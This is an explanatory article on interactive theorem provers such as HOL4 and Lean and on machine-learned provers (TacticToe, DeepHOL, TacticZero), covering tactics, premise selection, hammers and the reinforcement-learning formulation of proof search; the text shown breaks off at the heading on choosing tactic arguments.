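# Learning to prove theorems in interactive provers, and whether such provers could help verify AI systems

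## Interactive theorem provers and the choices a proof requires

An interactive theorem prover is a computer program that checks every step of a mathematical proof as a person, or another program, builds it by giving commands. Mathematicians use these provers to confirm long or delicate results, and engineers use them to prove that a compiler, a circuit or the core of an operating system behaves as intended. The best known provers include HOL4, HOL Light, Isabelle, Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq).

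The work is slow and needs experts. The proof of seL4, a small operating-system core, took 25 person-years, a figure that Lamont, Norrish and colleagues (2024) cite in *BAIT* when arguing for more automation. Researchers have therefore trained systems to issue the commands in the expert's place. *TacticZero* (Wu, Walder and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent of the same name for HOL4 that learned by trial and error, with no human proofs to copy. If agents of this kind became good and cheap enough, people could prove things about far more software, and some researchers hope that this would extend to AI systems.

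### What the machine checks

In logic, a formal proof is a sequence of statements ending with the theorem. Each statement either is an axiom, which is assumed without proof, or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule of inference. For example, the rule modus ponens lets us derive *b* from "*a* implies *b*" and *a*. An ordinary mathematical proof is meant to convince other mathematicians, and it leaves out steps they can fill in themselves. Tuerk's *Interactive Theorem Proving (ITP) Course Web Version* describes formal proofs as long, tedious and largely trivial, but very reliable, because a machine can check them without understanding anything.

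HOL4 enforces the rules through its programming language. A theorem in HOL4 is a value of a special data type, and only a small set of functions, called the kernel, can create values of that type. Each of these functions implements an axiom or a rule of inference. An early HOL tutorial, preserved in Debian as *proof.tex*, lists five axioms and eight primitive rules. The design goes back to Edinburgh LCF, a prover that Robin Milner and colleagues finished in 1979, and many later provers share it. Code outside the kernel can be complicated or faulty, but it can produce a theorem only by calling the kernel's functions, so every theorem it produces has a valid proof.

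This arrangement suits machine learning unusually well because nobody has to trust the neural network. It can propose steps that are wrong, irrelevant or random, and a bad proposal only wastes time. The guarantee still assumes that the kernel has no errors and that the user stated the right theorem. The kernel is small, but it can change. The HOL4 (2024) release notes list a new primitive rule for fast computation, and every such addition is more code that people have to trust.

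Almost nobody writes proofs at the level of the kernel, where a single proof may run to millions of steps. Users instead work backwards from a goal, which is a statement still to be proved. They apply a tactic, a command that replaces the goal with zero or more subgoals whose proofs together prove it. For the goal "A and B", the tactic `CONJ_TAC` returns the subgoals A and B. It also returns a function, the validation, which takes a theorem for A and a theorem for B and calls the kernel to combine them into a theorem for "A and B". When a tactic returns no subgoals, it has proved the goal. A badly written tactic might return subgoals whose proofs are not enough to prove the original goal, in which case the validation fails at the end or produces some other theorem. This wastes the user's time, but HOL4 has not accepted anything false.

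### A small proof, with a wrong turn

Wu and colleagues introduce the subject with the trivial theorem that if *p* and *q* are both true, then *p* and *q* are both true. In symbols, this is p ∧ q ⇒ p ∧ q, where ∧ means "and" and ⇒ means "implies".

The user first applies `strip_tac` repeatedly to take the statement apart. This leaves two subgoals to prove, p ⇒ q ⇒ p and p ⇒ q ⇒ q. The first means "if *p*, then if *q*, then *p*". HOL4 actually moves *p* and *q* to a separate list of assumptions, but Wu and colleagues write them as chained implications to keep each goal on one line.

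Suppose the user starts with the first subgoal. Since *p* can only be true or false, a proof by cases looks reasonable, and the user can do this by calling `Induct_on` with the argument *p*. This splits the subgoal into T ⇒ q ⇒ T and F ⇒ q ⇒ F, where T means true and F means false. With the other subgoal, there are now three open goals instead of two.

All three statements are true, and a patient user could finish the proof from here. But the position is worse than before, so an experienced user would go back to the two subgoals and try something else. The tactic `simp`, which simplifies a goal using known equations, proves p ⇒ q ⇒ p with no arguments. A second `simp` proves p ⇒ q ⇒ q, which completes the proof.

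In a talk, Wu, Norrish and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Interactive Theorem Proving in HOL4*, drew this search as a set of alternative lists of open goals. Numbered in the order of the story above, the lists are these:

| List | Goals still open | How it arose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | p ∧ q ⇒ p ∧ q | the original theorem |
| 1 | p ⇒ q ⇒ p, and p ⇒ q ⇒ q | `strip_tac` on list 0 |
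| 2 | T ⇒ q ⇒ T, and F ⇒ q ⇒ F, and p ⇒ q ⇒ q | `Induct_on` *p*, on the first goal of list 1 |
| 3 | p ⇒ q ⇒ q | `simp`, on the first goal of list 1 |
| 4 | none | `simp` on list 3 |

Wu and colleagues call each list a fringe. Each one is a partial proof, because proving every goal in any one list proves the theorem. The table also shows what the user decided at each step. After the wrong turn, the user had to choose a partial proof to continue (list 1 rather than list 2), a goal within it (the first), a tactic (`simp`) and the tactic's arguments (none). An agent that replaces the user has to make the same four choices at each step until some list is empty.

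### Why the search is hard

The toy theorem doesn't show the hardest choice, which is what arguments to give a tactic, because `simp` needed none. In a slightly more realistic example from Tuerk's course, the goal is to prove that a list joined to itself is twice as long as the original. Tuerk finishes the proof with one rewriting tactic that takes the names of two library theorems as arguments. One theorem gives the length of two joined lists as the sum of their lengths, and the other equates 2 × *n* with *n* + *n*. Tuerk found them by searching the library for theorems of the right shape.

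HOL4's standard library held 11,972 theorems when Gauthier and Kaliszyk exported it for *Premise Selection and External Provers for HOL4* (2015), and a user's own project adds more.

Other tactics take a term, meaning an expression in the logic, and no complete list of candidate terms exists. To prove that some number *n* satisfies *n* × *k* = *k* for every *k*, a HOL4 user has to supply the number 1. In a harder problem, the right expression might be a long formula that appears nowhere in the goal. Lamont and colleagues observe that learned systems commonly restrict arguments to expressions and theorems already available in the context, which keeps the choice finite but prevents the systems from finding some proofs.

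Of TacticZero's nine tactics, six take theorems as arguments, one (`Induct_on`) takes a term, and two take no arguments. If 1,000 theorems are available, the goal contains two variables, and each theorem-using tactic gets exactly one theorem, the agent has 6 × 1,000 + 2 + 2 = 6,004 possible commands for one goal. The toy proof was three commands long, and there are about 216 billion sequences of three such commands.

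Four of the six tactics accept lists of theorems. For each of these tactics, there are about 8 trillion ways to choose five theorems from 1,000 at a single step, ignoring order. This count excludes the choice of which partial proof to continue.

The prover does not report after each step whether the agent is getting closer to a proof. Such feedback might have made blind search workable. HOL4 returns an error when a tactic does not apply, and otherwise it returns the new subgoals, with no indication of whether they are any easier. They may even be false. For example, a tactic may legitimately replace the goal "*x* is at most *y*" with "*x* is less than *y*", because the second implies the first, but if *x* equals *y*, the new goal cannot be proved. The HOL4 (2025) beginners' guide warns that `metis_tac`, a general-purpose prover inside HOL4, often runs forever when it cannot prove the goal,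 so an agent also needs a time limit. The only certain sign of progress is an empty list of goals, which appears only when the proof is complete.

### Premise selection and hammers

Choosing which earlier theorems to use for a goal is called premise selection, and researchers have studied it as a separate problem. *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (Zhu, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes a selector typical of current ones. It turns the goal and each available theorem into vectors, then returns the theorems whose vectors point in the direction closest to the goal's. Zhu and colleagues trained it on existing proofs so that a goal's vector lies close to those of the theorems that helped to prove it. Their collection held 265,348 candidate theorems and definitions, and on average about 12 were relevant to each goal. The largest version of the selector placed 73% of the relevant ones among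 its first 32 suggestions.

Premise selection has mainly been used in hammers. A hammer sends a goal to an automatic theorem prover, such as E, Vampire or Z3, which searches for a proof without human guidance. First, a selector picks perhaps a hundred premises. A translator then rewrites them and the goal in the simpler logic that the automatic prover accepts. If that prover succeeds, a third component rebuilds the proof inside the interactive prover so that the kernel can check it. This check lets users benefit from a huge, fast outside program without having to trust it.

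Rebuilding the proof can fail, leaving the user with evidence that a proof exists but no theorem. HOL4's hammer extracts the premises used in the outside proof and passes them to Metis, a smaller prover whose steps the kernel can check. Metis must then find its own proof from those few premises. But Metis "cannot compete" with provers like Vampire, according to *Exploiting Instantiations from Paramodulation Proofs in Isabelle/HOL* (2025), so it may run out of time on a problem that Vampire solved easily.

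The translation is another weak point. *Goal Translation for a Hammer for Coq (Extended Abstract)* (2016) describes its translation as neither sound nor complete. Because the translation is unsound, the outside prover may prove a translated statement even when the original does not follow from its premises, which leaves no valid proof to rebuild in Coq.

These failures are uncommon in practice. Gauthier and Kaliszyk report that rebuilding typically succeeds more than 90% of the time in HOL4, and Zhu and colleagues found failures at this stage rare in Lean. Hammers fail on far more goals at earlier stages. The full system of Zhu and colleagues proved 30% of its test theorems with premises it selected itself and 41% with the premises from the human proofs. Better premise selection would therefore help a good deal, but most of the theorems would remain unproved even with every premise from the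 human proof. Some goals fail to translate, and others need a kind of reasoning that the automatic provers in that system do not support, such as induction, which a tactic-based agent can perform by calling `Induct_on`.

Hammers are still improving. In *Hammering with Vampire in Lean*, Bodingbauer and Kovács (October 2026) reported a tool that makes Vampire record the details of each inference and then replays the proof in Lean step by step, instead of having a weaker prover find it again. With ten seconds per theorem, it proved 96,289 of 196,083 theorems (49%) in Lean's mathematical library. The test supplied the premises of the original proofs, so this figure doesn't measure how well the premises can be found.

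### Proof search as a learning problem

A hammer makes one large attempt at one goal. To train an agent to make the whole sequence of decisions in a proof, Wu and colleagues describe proving as a Markov decision process, the standard setting for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical feedback on its own actions. In a Markov decision process, what happens next depends only on the present situation and the agent's action, not on earlier steps.

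The **state** is the set of partial proofs built so far, each with its open goals. An **action** is a choice of a partial proof, a goal in it, a tactic and the tactic's arguments. HOL4 then runs the tactic. If the tactic fails, runs out of time or changes nothing, the state stays the same. If it succeeds, the agent copies the chosen partial proof, replaces the goal in the copy with the new subgoals, and adds the copy to the state. The old partial proofs remain, so the agent can go back after a mistake by picking an older one, without a special command. The attempt ends when a partial proof has no open goals or the agent reaches its step limit.

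After each action the agent receives a **reward**, a number that is high for a finished proof and low or negative for a failure. Its **policy**, written π(a | s), is the probability that it takes action *a* in state *s*. A neural network computes these probabilities, and θ stands for all the network's adjustable weights. What the agent tries to make large is the **discounted return**, the sum of the rewards from step *t* onwards, with later ones counting for less:

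Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ is above 0 and at most 1. At 0.99, a reward ten steps away keeps about 90% of its value, which mildly favors short proofs.

Training means changing θ so that the expected return from the start of an attempt, J(θ), goes up. Usually one would work out how J changes with each weight and move the weights accordingly. But the return depends on what HOL4 does with each tactic, and nobody can differentiate through HOL4. REINFORCE, a method that Ronald Williams published in 1992, avoids the difficulty, because the gradient of J equals an average that needs only the agent's own probabilities and the returns it observed:

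∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Gₜ ∇ ln π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

E stands for the average over attempts made with the current policy, and ∇ ln π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction to move the weights to make action aₜ more likely. The update makes each action taken more likely in proportion to the return that followed it, or less likely if that return was negative. Wu and colleagues apply it one step at a time, as θ ← θ + α γᵗ Gₜ ∇ ln π(aₜ | sₜ), where α sets the size of the adjustment.

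The toy proof shows how crude this signal is. Suppose a finished proof earns 5, every other step earns 0, and γ is 0.99. An agent that goes straight to the answer takes three actions, each with a factor γᵗ Gₜ of 4.90. An agent that tries `Induct_on` first and then goes back takes four actions, each with a factor of 4.85, including the useless one. So REINFORCE encourages the detour almost as strongly as the steps of the direct proof. The difference shows only over many attempts, partly through the discount and partly because agents that take detours run out of steps more often. Lamont and colleagues name the high variance of these updates as a weakness of reinforcement learning for theorem proving. The problem gets worse when the agent almost never finishes a proof, because it has so few successes to learn from.

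### Programs as theorems

The same machinery works for programs as well as mathematics. To verify a program, a user describes in logic what the program does, writes a formal statement of what it must do, called a specification, and proves that the description implies the specification. The theorem about doubled lists is a small example, since joining lists and measuring their length are both short programs. Its proof covers every list, which no finite set of tests could do.

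Teaching slides from the University of New South Wales do the same for hardware. They define a one-bit adder as a pair of connected logic gates and specify that its output must equal the sum of its three inputs modulo 2. A single tactic, with three definitions as arguments, proves that the circuit meets the specification. For a compiler or an operating system, the statements are much longer and the proofs need thousands of intermediate theorems, but the user still chooses goals, tactics and arguments.

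Most current work on learned provers uses Lean, whose logic, dependent type theory, is richer than HOL4's. A Lean tactic builds an explicit proof object, which the kernel then checks. HOL4 does not keep the proof, and a theorem is valid because only the kernel's functions could have made it. Lean also has Mathlib, a single large library that gives a learning system far more to train on than HOL4's library does. Zhu and colleagues extracted the proofs of 206,005 theorems from Mathlib.

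## Choosing tactics from recorded proofs in TacticToe and DeepHOL

Most theorems in a prover's library come with the commands that someone used to prove them, so the library is also a record of expert decisions. Before TacticZero, two groups built provers that learned from such records. *TacticToe* (Gauthier, Kaliszyk and Urban, 2018) described a prover of the same name for HOL4, and *HOList* (Bansal, Loos and colleagues, 2019) described DeepHOL, a prover for HOL Light. The DeepHOL group then tested how much the human proofs had contributed.

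### Recording and ranking tactics

TacticToe learns from pairs, each made of a goal and the tactic that an expert applied to it. Collecting the pairs takes some work, because people write HOL4 proofs in a general programming language, Standard ML, and define their own abbreviations along the way. Gauthier, Kaliszyk and colleagues (2018), in a second paper called *TacticToe*, give this proof about lists as an example:

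`STRIP_TAC THEN LIST_INDUCT_TAC THEN ASM_REWRITE_TAC [MAP, APPEND]`

The name `LIST_INDUCT_TAC` is an abbreviation from the same file and is undefined elsewhere. TacticToe replaces such names with their definitions and marks every other name with the module it comes from. It then splits the proof into commands at each `THEN`, wraps each command in a function that saves it with the goal it acts on, and rebuilds the whole library. The example yields four pairs of commands and goals. The first two commands give one pair each, and the last gives two because it runs on both the base case and the inductive case.

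For a new goal, TacticToe looks up the recorded goals that most resemble it and ranks the tactics that experts used there. This is nearest-neighbour prediction, which needs no neural network. TacticToe describes each goal by a set of features, such as the names of its constants and variables, its types, and its subexpressions with a placeholder for every variable. The similarity of two goals *g* and *h* is a sum over the features *f* they share:

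sim(g, h) = Σ w(f)⁶

The weight *w*(*f*) is larger for rarer features. In its usual form, it is the logarithm of the number of recorded goals divided by the number that contain *f*. With 10,000 recorded goals, a symbol found in half of them has weight ln 2, about 0.7, and a constant found in only ten has weight ln 1,000, about 6.9. Once the weights are raised to the sixth power, sharing the rare constant counts almost a million times as much as sharing the common symbol.

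At first TacticToe could only repeat recorded commands with their original arguments, so it couldn't use a theorem that nobody had passed to a tactic. Gauthier, Kaliszyk and Urban partly got around this with a "small hammer", which calls Metis on every new goal with a few theorems that resemble the goal. The later version can also replace the theorems listed in a recorded command with the 16 most similar to the current goal. Most of the 16 are useless, but rewriting tactics and Metis usually ignore irrelevant theorems. On the 273 theorems that Gauthier and colleagues used for tuning, this raised the number of proofs from 156 to 199, the largest gain from any technique they tried.

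### From A* to Monte Carlo tree search

The top-ranked tactic is often wrong, so TacticToe must also be able to back up and try another. The first version adapted A*, an algorithm that finds short routes by adding the distance already covered to an estimate of the distance left. In TacticToe, each point on the route is a list of goals. The estimate of the distance left was the similarity score of the best untried tactic for the first goal in the list.

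TacticToe did better without this estimate. Of 860 theorems, it proved 20.8% when it chose where to continue by similarity alone, and 24.5% when it ignored similarity for this choice and preferred short partial proofs on which it had tried few tactics. This makes sense because a high score means only that an expert once met a similar goal, and doesn't indicate how much of the proof is left.

With the small hammer added, the first version of TacticToe proved 39% of 7,902 library theorems with a limit of five seconds each, compared with 32% for the best single strategy of HOL4's hammer in the same time. TacticToe did much better on lists, sorting and finite maps, where it could reuse specialized tactics for steps such as induction. HOL4's hammer did better on real and complex numbers, where most proofs consist of rewriting with related theorems.

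The later version replaced A* with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. In each round, TacticToe starts at the original theorem and walks down the tree of goals it has built so far. At every step it compares the results of the tactics already tried on the current goal, and follows the one with the highest value:

value = average evaluation + c × prior × √(visits to the parent) / (1 + visits to this result)

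The first term favors branches that have looked good so far. The second favors high-ranked tactics that the search has rarely followed. The prior is 1/2 for the top-ranked tactic, 1/4 for the next, 1/8 for the third, and so on. When an untried tactic looks better than continuing down an existing branch, TacticToe applies it, evaluates the resulting goals and passes the evaluation back to every point on the path.

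This version proved 66.4% of 7,164 theorems with a limit of 60 seconds. The automatic prover E proved 34.5% in the same time, and the two together proved 69.0%. Little of the rise from 39% came from the extra time, because TacticToe found 90% of its proofs within the first ten seconds. The new search probably mattered less than better tactic arguments, but its contribution is harder to judge because the tuning runs compared settings of Monte Carlo tree search with one another, not with A*. Learning to evaluate goals added only four proofs to the 199.

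### When a goal splits into several

When a tactic returned several subgoals, TacticToe always worked on the first unproved one and used that goal alone to evaluate the whole list until it was proved. If induction left an easy base case and a hopeless inductive case, the search would at first evaluate the list by the easy case alone.

*Learned Provability Likelihood for Tactical Search* (Gauthier, 2021) changed the search to spread its visits almost evenly over the unproved goals in a list and to multiply their estimated chances of success. A goal that TacticToe has already proved counts as 1. If two unproved goals have estimates of 0.9 and 0.1, the list gets 0.09, whereas the old rule would have given it the estimate of whichever goal came first.

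A neural network supplies the estimates. Gauthier trained it on 188,409 goals from successful searches, labelling a goal positive if the search had proved it and negative if not. On 15,948 theorems with a 30-second limit, the network raised the number of proofs from 8,812 to 8,913, gaining 239 theorems and losing 138. Both versions used the new way of combining goals, so the figures measure only the network's effect.

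The small gain is not surprising. About 82% of the training goals had negative labels, so calling every goal unprovable would have been right about 82% of the time. The network's accuracy on held-out goals was only slightly higher, at 84.7%. The labels were also rough, because a goal was labeled negative whenever the search ended before proving it, even if it was provable. AlphaProof, a later system from Google DeepMind, combined learned estimates with tree search on a much larger scale.

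### DeepHOL

The HOList environment lets an outside program send tactics to HOL Light and get subgoals back. Bansal and colleagues built the DeepHOL prover on it. TacticToe compares goals by features that its designers picked, whereas DeepHOL learns its own features from goals and theorems represented as strings of symbols.

Like the Lean premise selector described earlier, its network turns the goal *g* into a vector G(g) and each available theorem *t* into a vector P(t). From G(g), the network ranks a fixed set of 41 tactics. In the best version, it then scores every theorem as a possible argument for a given tactic *T*:

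r(t) = C(G(g), P(t), T)

Here C is another network that combines the three inputs. DeepHOL can compute P(t) in advance for every theorem in the library, so ranking thousands of them for a new goal takes little computation.

DeepHOL's search is much simpler than TacticToe's. It is breadth-first, so it works on every open goal at one level before going deeper. For each goal, it runs the ranked tactics in order until a set number have succeeded or failed. When two tactics lead to the same subgoal, DeepHOL stores it only once. Otherwise, the search could rewrite an expression back and forth forever.

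Bansal and colleagues first trained the network to imitate human proofs, and it proved 32.65% of 3,225 validation theorems. They then added a loop. In each round, DeepHOL attempted 2,000 random training theorems with the latest network and added the proofs it found to the human proofs in its training data. With the loop, DeepHOL proved 38.9%.

Bansal and colleagues call this reinforcement learning, but Lamont and colleagues class it as supervised learning, because the network trains on labelled examples. The labels come only from successful proofs, so the network learns nothing from failed attempts. More recently, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) used the same basic loop in *REAP*, training a small Lean prover on the proofs it found itself while keeping a separate premise selector fixed.

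### Learning without human proofs

DeepHOL's loop began with human proofs. Bansal, Szegedy and colleagues (2019) removed them in *Learning to Reason in Large Theories without Imitation*, and the loop almost stopped working. An untrained network picks premises almost at random from about 10,000 theorems, so it proves very little, and without new proofs it has nothing to learn from. The final network proved 7.0% of the validation theorems.

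To address this, they added premises the network had not chosen. For each goal, they took some theorems from the network's ranking and others from a simple formula that scores a theorem by the rare symbols it shares with the goal, much as TacticToe does. They also dropped 10% of the goal's symbols at random each time, so repeated attempts at the same goal would get different suggestions.

The formula selects premises poorly. Its first 128 suggestions contained only 31% of the premises that human provers had used. But HOL Light's tactics often still work when given some irrelevant premises. When eight random theorems were added to steps from human proofs, the general-purpose tactic `MESON` still succeeded 87% of the time, and rewriting gave the same result 93% of the time. With 32 extra theorems, `MESON` succeeded only 6% of the time. DeepHOL could therefore include a limited number of unnecessary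 premises and remove them later. After each successful proof, it tried removing the premises one at a time, discarded those that made no difference, and trained the network to rank them lower.

| Training | Validation theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Human proofs only, no loop | 49.95% |
| Loop without human proofs or added premises | 7.0% |
| Loop without human proofs, with added premises | 56.3% |
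| Loop with human proofs and added premises | 59.9% |

All four used a newer network design than the original DeepHOL, which is why imitation alone did much better than the earlier 32.65%. The prover trained without human proofs came within four percentage points of the one trained with them, and it beat pure imitation. This last comparison is uneven, because training by imitation did not involve running a prover, while one run of the loop used more than 25 years of processor time.

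When the formula chose all the premises and the network learned only which tactics to use, the loop proved 43% of the validation theorems at some point during training. It proved 64% when the network also learned to choose premises.

Even without human proofs, DeepHOL had a lot of human help. People had stated the theorems and put them in order, and DeepHOL could use every earlier theorem as a premise. Many theorems in a library exist because someone needed them for a later proof, so the list itself is a partial guide to how the proofs go.

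### What the designers fixed by hand

Neither system learned all the choices that a proof requires:

| Choice | TacticToe, later version | DeepHOL |
|---|---|---|
| Goal to work on | first unproved goal in a list, until Gauthier's change | every open goal, level by level |
| Tactic | similarity to recorded goals | learned, from 41 tactics |
| Theorems as arguments | fixed similarity formula | learned |
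| Terms as arguments | none predicted | none |

TacticToe can repeat a recorded command that contains a term, such as induction on a variable called *l*, but in the main test it could not choose a new term. In a side experiment, Gauthier and colleagues let it try the 16 most suitable subexpressions of the goal, which improved its success rate by about four percent. DeepHOL leaves out tactics that take terms, so it could not have directly helped the user in the earlier example who had to supply the number 1.

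### Why one proof is a misleading teacher

Imitation is also limited by its data. *Premise Selection for Mathematics by Corpus Analysis and Kernel Methods* (2011) notes that the library of Mizar, another proof system, contains exactly one proof of each theorem, although other proofs are possible. A learner that treats only the premises of that proof as useful will mislabel some theorems that are useful in other proofs.

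One of TacticToe's proofs shows how this happens. The theorem is that two numbers have only one greatest common divisor. The human proof uses the fact that two numbers that divide each other are equal. TacticToe found a longer proof that splits the problem into cases, and in some of them it uses the fact that a divisor of a positive number is never larger than the number. A learner trained only on the human proof would treat this second fact as useless for the theorem.

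Piotrowski and Urban (2018), in *ATPboost*, call such a wrongly labelled premise a false negative. Their experiments suggest that the bias is real but hard to remove. Their system proved 6% more test theorems with 16 random negatives for each positive than with one, so negative examples help even when some are wrong. The system also did better when it learned only from the shortest proofs than when it treated the premises of every known proof as useful.

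The bias affects the two provers differently. Nearest-neighbour methods like TacticToe's typically use no negative examples, so an unused tactic gets no credit but also no penalty. DeepHOL's network, by contrast, trains on negative examples. Some are random theorems, and few of these are likely to be useful because the library is so large. The premises that DeepHOL discards after a proof are riskier negatives. Suppose theorems A and B could each finish a goal, and DeepHOL passes both to the tactic. After the proof, it tries removing the lower-ranked one first, finds that the proof still works, and trains the network to rank that theorem even lower. The loop partly offsets this because it can find proofs that no human recorded and learn from their premises.

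Zhu and colleagues later dealt with a narrower version of the problem. Their training method uses one goal's premises as negative examples for other goals, except when the other goal's recorded proof also uses the premise. This exclusion improved their selector, but the method can still treat a useful theorem as a negative example if the theorem appears only in an unrecorded proof.

Lamont and colleagues see avoiding this bias as an advantage of reinforcement learning. An agent such as TacticZero needs no labels for premises and is rewarded for any proof it finishes, whichever premises it uses.

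## TacticZero's policy for goals, tactics and arguments

TacticToe and DeepHOL learned to choose tactics but used fixed rules to decide which goals to work on. Wu and colleagues designed TacticZero to learn that decision too. They gave it one neural network to choose a partial proof, another to choose a tactic and a third to choose the tactic's arguments, and trained all three together on the rewards from whole proof attempts.

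### Fringes and actions

TacticZero's state is a numbered list of fringes, the partial proofs from the toy example, written s(0), s(1), s(2) and so on. The list starts with one fringe, which contains only the theorem.

An action has four parts, (i, j, t, c). It applies tactic *t*, with arguments *c*, to goal *j* of fringe *i*, and both numberings start at 0. If the tactic succeeds, the updated copy of fringe *i* goes onto the end of the list. The toy proof, including its wrong turn, takes four actions:

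| Action | New fringe | Goals still open in it |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, `strip_tac`, none) | 1 | p ⇒ q ⇒ p, and p ⇒ q ⇒ q |
| (1, 0, `Induct_on`, *p*) | 2 | T ⇒ q ⇒ T, and F ⇒ q ⇒ F, and p ⇒ q ⇒ q |
| (1, 0, `simp`, none) | 3 | p ⇒ q ⇒ q |
| (3, 0, `simp`, none) | 4 | none |

The action in the third row begins with 1 instead of 2 because the agent returns to an earlier fringe rather than continuing the newest one.

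The list grows by at most one fringe per step. TacticZero has at most 50 steps per theorem, so it never chooses among more than 50 fringes.

However, progress on one fringe doesn't carry over to the others. If the agent proves p ⇒ q ⇒ q while working from fringe 2 and then returns to fringe 1, the same goal is still open there, and the agent needs another step to prove it.

### Turning formulas into vectors

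An encoder network first turns each goal and theorem into a vector of 256 numbers. Wu and colleagues feed it formulas in Polish notation, which puts each operator before what it applies to. For example, p ∧ q ⇒ p becomes ⇒ ∧ p q p, which needs no brackets.

The encoder is half of an autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to compress an input into a short code and rebuild the input from it. Wu and colleagues trained it on 4,360 definitions and theorems from HOL4's library before reinforcement learning began. They then kept it fixed, so the rewards never changed how the agent represented a goal.

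This is a weakness, because an autoencoder keeps whatever helps it to write the formula out again, which may not be what matters in a proof. Lamont and colleagues checked by taking a formula and finding the one with the most similar vector. They tried this with

s ⊆ t ⇔ s ∪ t = t

which means that *s* is a subset of *t* exactly when the union of *s* and *t* is just *t*. TacticZero's encoder placed it closest to

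SURJ f s t ⇔ IMAGE f s = t

which is about functions from *s* onto *t*. The two formulas look alike on the page, but the second mentions neither subsets nor unions. Lamont and colleagues also trained an encoder of their own on premise selection. It placed the subset formula closest to another fact about subsets, that *s* is a subset of *t* exactly when removing the elements of *t* from *s* leaves nothing.

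TacticZero's other networks take only these vectors as input. If two goals have nearly the same vector, the agent will treat them in nearly the same way, even if they need quite different proofs.

### Choosing a fringe

A network called V_goal takes the vector of a goal and returns one number, which should be higher for easier goals. The score of a fringe is the sum over its goals:

vᵢ = Σ V_goal(g), for all goals *g* in fringe *i*

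A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

π(fringe i | s) = exp(vᵢ) / Σₖ exp(vₖ)

The agent samples a fringe from this distribution. Every fringe has a nonzero probability of being drawn, so the agent can return to one it has not picked for many steps.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose the agent has started the toy proof well, with `strip_tac` and then `simp` on the first subgoal. Suppose also that V_goal gives −1 to the original theorem, 0.3 to p ⇒ q ⇒ p and 1.0 to p ⇒ q ⇒ q. The state now has three fringes:

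| Goals still open | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| p ∧ q ⇒ p ∧ q | −1 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| p ⇒ q ⇒ q | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.40 |
| p ⇒ q ⇒ p, and p ⇒ q ⇒ q | 1.3 | 3.67 | 0.54 |

The agent has just proved p ⇒ q ⇒ p, and one more `simp` would complete the proof. But the agent is more likely to go back to the fringe where p ⇒ q ⇒ p is still open, because that goal adds 0.3 to the score. The score can't be a correct measure of how easy a fringe is to prove, since adding a goal can never make a fringe easier.

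Wu and colleagues justify the sum by saying that the agent must prove every goal in the fringe, that V_goal outputs logits, and that the chances of proving the goals are independent. A logit is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where *p* is a probability, so adding logits multiplies the odds. But the probability that several independent events all happen is the product of their probabilities, so the sum should use the logarithms of the probabilities instead. With logits, including a goal that has a better than even chance of being proved raises the total, because its odds are above 1.

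We can redo the example with log-probabilities. Read as logits, the three goal scores mean that the agent has a 27% chance of proving the original theorem, 57% for p ⇒ q ⇒ p and 73% for p ⇒ q ⇒ q. The chance of proving both subgoals is then 0.57 × 0.73, or about 42%. A softmax over the log-probabilities picks each fringe in proportion to these chances:

| Goals still open | Chance of proving them all | Log-probability | Probability of choosing the fringe |
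|---|---|---|---|
| p ∧ q ⇒ p ∧ q | 0.27 | −1.31 | 0.19 |
| p ⇒ q ⇒ q | 0.73 | −0.31 | 0.51 |
| p ⇒ q ⇒ p, and p ⇒ q ⇒ q | 0.42 | −0.87 | 0.30 |

Now the agent favors the fringe with one goal left. The logarithm of a probability is never above 0, so an extra goal can't raise a fringe's score. An empty fringe gets 0, the highest possible score, as a finished proof should. Under TacticZero's rule an empty fringe would also score 0, but the two unfinished fringes scored higher, at 1.0 and 1.3. That does no harm in itself, because the attempt ends as soon as a fringe is empty.

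The 2021 change to TacticToe avoids the problem because it multiplies the subgoals' estimated chances, which is equivalent to adding their logarithms. Gauthier regards the product as a lower bound because it treats the subgoals as independent when they may not be. For example, if two subgoals depend on the same lemma, an agent that can prove one can probably prove the other.

It's hard to say how much the sum of logits hurt TacticZero's performance. Training adjusts V_goal's scores so that the agent's choices of fringe lead to higher rewards, not so that the scores give accurate probabilities. It could in principle push the scores of most goals below 0, so that extra goals usually counted against a fringe. But the formula doesn't guarantee this, and an unfamiliar goal could still get a positive score. Despite this flaw, the learned choice of fringes did better than fixed search orders in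 Wu and colleagues' tests.

### Why it always takes the first goal

Once the agent has picked a fringe, it always works on the first goal in it. Wu and colleagues reason that the order makes no difference because the agent has to prove all the goals in a fringe anyway. In HOL4, proving one goal also leaves the others unchanged, which is not true of every prover. In Lean, two subgoals can share an unknown expression, and proving one may determine that expression in the other.

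The order does affect how soon the agent detects a hopeless fringe. If a fringe has an easy goal followed by a false one, the agent may spend several of its 50 steps on the easy goal before it reaches the false one. A person would probably look at the doubtful goal first.

TacticZero has some protection because a fringe's score includes all its goals. If V_goal gives the false goal a very low number, the agent will tend to avoid that fringe from the start.

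### Choosing a tactic

A second network, V_tactic, takes the vector of the chosen goal and returns one score for each of the nine tactics. Another softmax turns these into probabilities:

π(t | s, g) = softmax(V_tactic(g))

Wu and colleagues allow the agent these tactics:

| Tactic | Arguments | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| `drule` | one theorem | draws a new fact from the theorem and an assumption |
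| `irule` | one theorem | replaces the goal with the conditions under which the theorem implies it |
| `simp` | list of theorems | simplifies the goal |
| `fs` | list of theorems | simplifies the assumptions as well as the goal |
| `rw` | list of theorems | simplifies the goal and takes it apart |
| `metis_tac` | list of theorems | searches for a complete proof of the goal |
| `Induct_on` | one term | starts a proof by induction |
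| `eq_tac` | none | splits "A if and only if B" into two implications |
| `strip_tac` | none | removes the outermost "for all", "and" or "implies" |

These tactics are general-purpose, and people use many others. In their 2020 talk, Wu and colleagues presented an earlier experiment on HOL4's theory of lists, in which 198 of 444 theorems were provable with this set.

V_tactic takes the goal as input, but not the tactics the agent has already tried on it. A failed tactic leaves the state unchanged, so the agent chooses its next step with the same probabilities and may repeat the mistake. If V_tactic gives `eq_tac` a probability of 0.95 on a goal where the tactic doesn't apply, an agent that stays on that goal will fail 19 times on average before it tries anything else. Only a different random choice can end the repetition within an attempt, although training penalizes such failures and should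 make them rarer over time.

### Choosing the arguments

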